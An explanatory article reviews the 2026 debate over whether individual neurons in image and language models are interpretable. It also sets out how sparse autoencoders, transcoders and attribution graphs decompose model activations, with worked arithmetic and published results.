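In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The essay carries some weight because he helped find the original examples. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

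Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination. It was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

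Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. This made 99–100% of the neurons in the previously unreadable last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

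The retraining is good evidence about InceptionV1, since a shortage of neurons can't explain a mess that disappears without adding any. The retraining is weaker evidence about large language models. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, objects that many of the essay's experiments compress a layer severely, in one case to 10 neurons. Superposition works well only in high dimensions, so he wouldn't have expected to see it there. The overlap of 0.32 in 10 dimensions supports his objection. With that much interference, merging similar things may work better than superposition.

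Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with a pattern called recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

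Heimersheim likes this idea more than the essay's broader claims. In his paraphrase of one example, a neuron represents meadows early in training. When the network later learns to distinguish dogs, tennis balls and flowers, the neuron may help to represent those too, because it was already active on photographs containing them. The combination is then less arbitrary than it would be under superposition. But a neuron that responds to dogs and tennis balls still has more than one meaning, and a reader needs to know its history to see why those meanings belong together.

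### What "pole" means

The estimates for language models count poles rather than neurons. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and multiply them after applying a nonlinear function to the gate:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values just below zero. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be positive or negative.

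| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation pushes the stream towards w and a negative one pushes it towards −w, so the two signs, called the neuron's poles, can have different effects. If positive activations mean "Colorado" and negative ones mean "past tense", the neuron has two meanings but each pole has only one.

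Each pole covers two cases, because the table shows two ways of reaching each sign. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes a tool for studying gated neurons, reports that the four sign combinations sometimes do quite different things. In this example, though, an open gate produces an activation 20 times as strong as a closed one does.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Its direction is fixed, and the text determines how strongly the neuron pushes along it.

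The dispute over neurons in language models involves three questions: whether people can label a neuron, whether the label covers everything the neuron does, and whether many such labels together explain how the network works. The evidence for answering yes is strongest for the first question and weakest for the third.

### Can people label a neuron?

Cammarata's best-known estimate, from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% more have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

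That is far from 1.7%, but the two figures measure different things. The OpenAI project tested whether a description could predict activations, while Cammarata's estimate depends on what one counts as a single job and how far down the list of activations one looks. For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other sea voyages and steam engines. A strict judge might count three jobs there. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% as a rough estimate.

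Some of the improvement comes from better tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions because the software used only the text before each token. When Cammarata looked at the text that followed, he found that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic make this change of viewpoint systematic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, which covers only when it fires, doesn't explain the connection. The program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output.

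Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to read what a neuron adds. The J-lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects what the model does later, averaged over many positions in many texts. This lets it translate a direction into words. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is compatible with the observation that made people give up on neurons. Password crackers and Gospels are unrelated inputs, so someone judging this neuron by its inputs alone could reasonably call it polysemantic. It has a clear label only because Shone and Dunlap look at its output. The J-lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. A contribution that doesn't correspond to any word would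 probably be hard to see with either version.

The most detailed study is Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

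They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Another model, given only a neuron's description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is for telling such passages apart from random text, which is a fairly easy test. A description as vague as "American states" would do well for the Colorado neuron, because random text seldom mentions any state. A harder test would replace the random text with passages about Utah. Writing text that sets a record is also harder, because a vague description gives the model little guidance on what to write. These results make it hard to maintain that most neurons have no describable role.

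### Does the label cover everything the neuron does?

People usually label a neuron from its strongest activations. Heimersheim worries that these give a plausible but incomplete picture of the neuron, and uses the example of one that Cammarata's essay associates with Christmas. If that neuron is also weakly active on thousands of other texts, the label "Christmas" may leave out much of what the neuron contributes.

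Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter by removing them from a mixture-of-experts model. Many of this model's layers contain small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept these neurons' 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

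Suppose the loss had been 2.0, measured as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right next token. That change would then lower the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small drop after deleting more than nine tenths of the activations, which suggests that describing the strong activations covers most of what matters for the model's predictions on average.

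However, an average can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues also report on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in the last row of the table above, where the gate and up values are both negative. If so, some activations matter for reasoning even though they look negligible.

The test kept all the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token in addition to the experts that the router chooses. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted those neurons as well and found that the test had kept about 18% of the active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The model still needs only a small share of its neurons, but that share is about one and a half times the original figure of 7.8%.

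The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens into groups with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. So part of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

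The most direct test of completeness is to replace a neuron with its description. A judge model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text, and researchers then run the network with these predictions in place of the real values. If ablating the neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best substitute the method allows would undo 0.008 of this increase, then a description that undoes 0.004 has repaired 50% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions repaired 73% in the range where the neurons fire strongly.

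This result is much better than the 2023 scores suggested. But even where descriptions work best, they fail to restore the other 27%, and Tigges and colleagues find that weaker activations are harder to describe precisely. A researcher can learn roughly what a neuron is for from a label that restores 73%, but can't use the label to replace the neuron.

Completeness also depends on the texts on which researchers test a neuron. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary text contains few such situations. A mode as rare as the tornado one could be missing from a smaller sample, and a neuron that does something dangerous only in odd circumstances might get a harmless label. Hendrycks and Hiscott raised the same objection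 about rare cases, and a high average score doesn't answer it.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neurons scored worse on two measures of completeness and were less interpretable. The paper attributes this to AlexNet spreading its representations over many neurons. The result shows that neurons aren't automatically the best parts just because the network computes with them, but it may not carry over to current models if Cammarata is right that later changes in architecture made neurons more readable.

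### Do the labels add up to an account of the network?

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, people's ability to understand the network would still depend on how many neurons contribute to each answer and how they combine.

inneratom-ai measured the first of these in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and found the smallest set of neurons that stayed within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in every family of dense models, which are those without experts.

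| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten words per label, the labels for 286,000 neurons would total almost 2.9 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 190 hours, for a single token. For a person trying to follow a computation, the number of active neurons matters more than the fraction that are active, so larger networks are harder to follow even as they get sparser.

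People rarely need to explain everything that goes into a token, though. They more often want to know why a model gave one answer instead of another, which can involve far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (first released in November 2025), Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce traced circuits made of MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had found that neuron circuits needed many more parts than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. After changing the method, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits that were as sparse and faithful as the feature circuits. Around 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

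A person can read 100 labels in a few minutes. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow grammatical skill, and a circuit for it explains nothing else the model does with the same sentence.

Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still follow how the model recalls it even though no single neuron holds the answer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to add up neurons' outputs across layers, because a reader doesn't have to relearn what they mean in each one.

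Heimersheim still doubts that labelled neurons will be enough. He argues that language models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. If so, there aren't enough neurons for each computation to have its own. This goes beyond the 2022 toy model, which only stores features in a small space. Heimersheim calls this kind of storage representation in superposition. He uses computation in superposition for cases where a network also calculates more functions than it has neurons.

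A made-up example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has 100 on/off inputs, only two of which are ever on at once, and must identify which pair is on. Giving each possible pair its own AND neuron would take 4,950 neurons. Instead, the network could use 2,000 neurons, each connected to ten inputs chosen at random, with activation ReLU(sum of its ten inputs − 1). Each neuron then fires whenever any two of its ten inputs are on.

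About 18 of the 2,000 neurons are connected to both x₁ and x₂. If those two inputs are on, all 18 fire, and their average is 1. If x₁ and some other input are on, about 8% of the 18 fire on average, and if two other inputs are on, fewer than 1% do. The next layer can therefore average these neurons to detect fairly reliably whether x₁ and x₂ are both on, and it can do the same for nearly every other pair.

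Each neuron here responds to 45 different pairs. The label "any two of these ten inputs" is correct and complete, but it reveals almost nothing about what the network is computing, because that depends on the average over a group of neurons. A network like this would pass a test of whether people can describe its neurons and still be hard to understand neuron by neuron. Nobody has shown that large language models mostly work this way, but Goodfire's results don't rule it out for the harder parts of what these models do. A clear result on 10 neurons couldn't rule it out, because the averaging requires many neurons.

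Other researchers had reacted similarly to Cammarata's essay before the November studies appeared. According to Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

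Potts's objection is now somewhat weaker, because Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have added experiments to what was mostly an informal essay. Neither group has yet answered Hilton's objection. The account doesn't explain how Hilton arrived at 0.01%, so the figure is best treated as a strong opinion rather than a measurement. But it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, just as a reader may know 90% of the words in a language and still understand very little of what is written in it if nobody has worked out its grammar.

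The 90% estimate still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to provide one. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

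## Decomposing activations into features and circuits

If a network stores its learned features in superposition, each feature is a direction that spans many neurons, and researchers have to find these directions before they can label the features. The usual method is dictionary learning, which searches for a large set of directions (the dictionary) such that a few of them add up to the network's activations on any given input.

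### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run the network on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream. They then train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, on these recordings. Its first half, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and computes a strength for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

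x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries in use and is weighted by λ.

In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions, which here represent two neurons. The features' directions, rounded, are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with all constants set to zero. If a text contains the second feature at strength 2, the neurons' activations are (−1, 1.73). The encoder's sums are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns 2 × d₂, which equals the original activations, (−1, 1.73).

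| Feature present, at strength 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 1.73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, while each dictionary entry responds to one.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more entries than neurons can express the same activations in many ways. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild (−1, 1.73) exactly, but they add up to 5 instead of 2, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

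The penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage. Lowering f₂ from 2 to 1.95 adds only 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the trained autoencoder slightly underestimates the strength of features.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations, and studied a 4,096-entry dictionary most closely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently reported similar work on other language models.

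To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it and guess what they have in common. One of the 4,096 features seemed to respond to Arabic script. This guess is easy to check because each script's characters have known ranges of character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active.

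The feature also failed to activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the main feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on what the network did with the activations afterwards. No single neuron would have revealed the feature, since the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

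Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because it was easy to test. To test the whole dictionary, they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the loss. The reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP layer's improvement to the model's predictions, and those from the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. These figures measure how much of the layer's contribution the dictionary captures, but not how much of that contribution people understand.

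### Larger models and newer autoencoders

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) moved from this small test model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. The team trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the model's middle layer. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text.

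The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and artificially strengthening it produced a version of the model known as Golden Gate Claude. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time this feature is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The Arabic feature had the same problem when weakly active, but its strong activations matched the label almost perfectly.

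Researchers have since changed how autoencoders keep the number of active features low, mostly to avoid shrinkage. According to Barez and colleagues, the original penalty now serves mainly as a baseline for comparison. Four alternatives are common:

- Gated autoencoders decide whether a feature is present in one calculation and estimate its strength in another.
- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. They set scores below the threshold to zero and leave higher ones unchanged.
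- Top-k autoencoders keep the k highest scores for each input, with k usually between 32 and 150, and set the rest to zero.
- Batch Top-k autoencoders share this allowance across a group of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

The main public collections for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models use JumpReLU, while the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 uses Top-k. Barez and colleagues find no variant that is best for every purpose. They also warn that rebuilding the activations more accurately with the same number of features doesn't reliably make the features more useful.

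### Replacing a layer instead of describing its output

A dictionary lists the features present at one point in a network, but it doesn't show how the network computed them. A researcher could train one autoencoder on the activations before an MLP layer and another on the activations after it, but the effect of an earlier feature on a later one would pass through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so it could depend on the rest of the text.

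A transcoder is a sparse network trained to compute an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its equations are almost the same as those of an autoencoder, which instead learns to reconstruct the activations it is given. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders in place of MLP layers to trace a feature's causes backwards through a model, one step at a time.

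This makes the connections between features simple. Suppose a "Dallas" feature adds (2, 1) to the residual stream for each unit of its activation, and a "Texas" feature in a later layer reads the stream with the weights (0.5, −0.5). The connection between them is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, points out that this number is the same for every input as long as the path runs only through MLP layers.

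*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens circuits. When a model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each mostly passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in the first layer. On average, its paths from input to output have 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

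But the shorter circuit can be less faithful to the original model. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, which the cross-layer version does not show. If the original model does this too, the shorter circuit omits part of its computation.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train, because every layer needs a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 decoders instead of 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a set for Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized open model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

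Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. They tested it by using it in place of all the model's MLP layers. The resulting model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a substitute that so often predicts a different token can't explain the original by itself.

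### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues get around this by building a corrected substitute for each prompt. They run the original model and record how its attention heads weight the tokens, along with the scaling factors that keep its activations in a normal range. They hold these numbers fixed, replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, and add "error nodes" containing whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild. The error nodes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, even if the two work in different ways.

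With attention and scaling fixed, the features affect each other through simple sums. An attribution graph displays these effects as a network of nodes and arrows. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from node s to node t is

Aₛₜ = (activation of s) × (connection from s to t)

If the Dallas feature has an activation of 4, its arrow to the Texas feature has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes −0.1, the Texas feature's total is 2.2. The Texas feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

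A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each arrow and rescale the arrows entering every node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, then A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The total is

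B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose Dallas supplies 60% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies half the input to the output. The path through Texas then has a strength of 0.3. If a direct arrow from Dallas supplies another 10% of the output's input, Dallas has a total influence of 0.4.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes. The next table shows the trade-off for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding errors.

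| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then form supernodes by grouping nodes that play the same role in the prompt, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every case, so the final diagrams depend partly on human judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual grouping.

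### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs and a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, but the model might instead have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

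The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital features together activate "say Austin" features. The other route consists of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values:

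- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

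They then gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. If the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features with California ones should not produce California's capital. The measurements of other features are weaker evidence, because Lindsey and colleagues' method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects in earlier layers. The interventions also push activations well outside their normal range. These experiments show that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much the two-step route contributes compared with the direct one.

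### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. This is their own judgement about prompts they chose, so it isn't a success rate for typical chatbot use. They present the published cases as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both the original model and the substitute, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

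Circuits found in one model may also be missing from another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit", the word that ended the second line, were active before the model wrote any of that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for this kind of planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and found little of it in couplets, even though the models often rhymed correctly.

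Differences in method make such comparisons harder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that the original work doesn't report how strongly it activated the features in its poetry experiments. Outside researchers have been able to build their own graphs since May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open-weight models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images.

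### Features that split

A single feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. With 512 dictionary entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more.

Splitting can reveal real distinctions. Two of the three base64 features responded mainly to letters and to digits. The third seemed to follow no clear rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. A small dictionary had one feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "theorem" more likely. A larger dictionary had a separate feature for "the" in machine learning writing, which made words such as "dataset" more likely.

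But the resulting features can be too narrow for the question a researcher wants to answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders rebuilt activations more accurately, but their features were even less general. Grouping features into supernodes helps, but researchers may need a different group for each prompt.

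### Features with holes in them

Feature absorption is more misleading because a feature can look general but fail on specific cases. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short" because a separate "short" feature activates instead.

The sparsity penalty alone can cause this. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for everything else about "short" is (0, 1), so the word produces the activations (1, 1). Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), can rebuild the same activations with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Since both reconstructions are exact, training favours the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short".

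The same arithmetic can merge unrelated properties that happen to occur together. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

A strong penalty can instead remove the specific features and keep only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a family such as fruit, with members such as apples and pears. They penalise the number of active features rather than their strength. If k members are present, giving each its own feature costs kλ. A single "fruit" feature costs λ plus the error from ignoring what distinguishes the members, which is α²k if α is the size of each member's distinctive part. The single feature is cheaper when

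λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For two members with α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the specific features disappear, whereas in the other kind the general feature fails to activate in some cases. In all 30 of their tests on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The formula shows that whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or "apple" can depend on a setting the researcher chose, even if the network represents both.

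Several fixes aim to represent general and specific features together. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries in which the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activations on their own, which favors general features in the early entries. *Tree SAE* arranges features in a hierarchy. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) uses more flexible graphs, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' observation that features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

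*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual penalty, which treats each input separately and so doesn't ensure that the autoencoder represents a concept the same way across inputs. It adds a term to encourage this consistency, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no drop in reconstruction accuracy. Researchers using any of these methods must still decide which level of detail matters. Studying how a model handles fruit, for example, requires a different feature than studying how it tells apples from pears.

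### The part the dictionary misses

Autoencoders and transcoders never rebuild activations perfectly. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error averaged 21.7%, with about 235 features active per token. Attribution graphs represent this error with error nodes, which have no incoming arrows or labels, so the graphs don't show what produced the error or what it means.

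Errors are worst on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, with scrambled spelling and capital letters, to write malicious software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual inputs often matter most.

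Larger dictionaries reduce the error. Skip transcoders can also reduce it by adding a direct linear path from a layer's input to its output, which leaves less for the sparse features to reconstruct. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin use skip transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, with 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models.

A more drastic repair is to change the model itself. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers continue training a language model so that its activations become sparse combinations of an autoencoder's features. In a 2026 version, researchers train the model and autoencoder together while keeping the feature directions perpendicular, which makes it easier to identify the features uniquely. The model largely keeps its abilities, but the explanations then apply to the altered model, which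 may not work the same way as the original.

The standard graph shows only active features, so it can also miss features that matter because they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when the researcher already has some idea of which comparison to make.

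### Attention is held fixed

Because attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But it leaves out the interesting step, in which an attention head probably selected that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

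In harder cases, this can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed little more than that the model said "B" because it had received information from option B. In separate experiments, the researchers found features that marked the correct option, but they still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

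Attention is hard to decompose because it depends on pairs of features. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a head computes a score from both. If aᵢ and cⱼ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, the score has the form

score = Σ aᵢcⱼmᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for each pair of features. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 products to consider for one head and one pair of tokens. These are feature interactions of the same kind as x₁·x₂, now between learned features instead of inputs.

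Researchers can rank these pairs and examine the largest. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites a paper on this approach called *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. But the problem remains largely unsolved. Barez and colleagues describe attention outputs as the least studied place to apply sparse autoencoders, and *DifFRACT* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still hold attention fixed.

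### Features that aren't single directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that each feature is a direction, and that a larger activation along it means the feature is more strongly present. Some concepts don't fit this pattern. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions.

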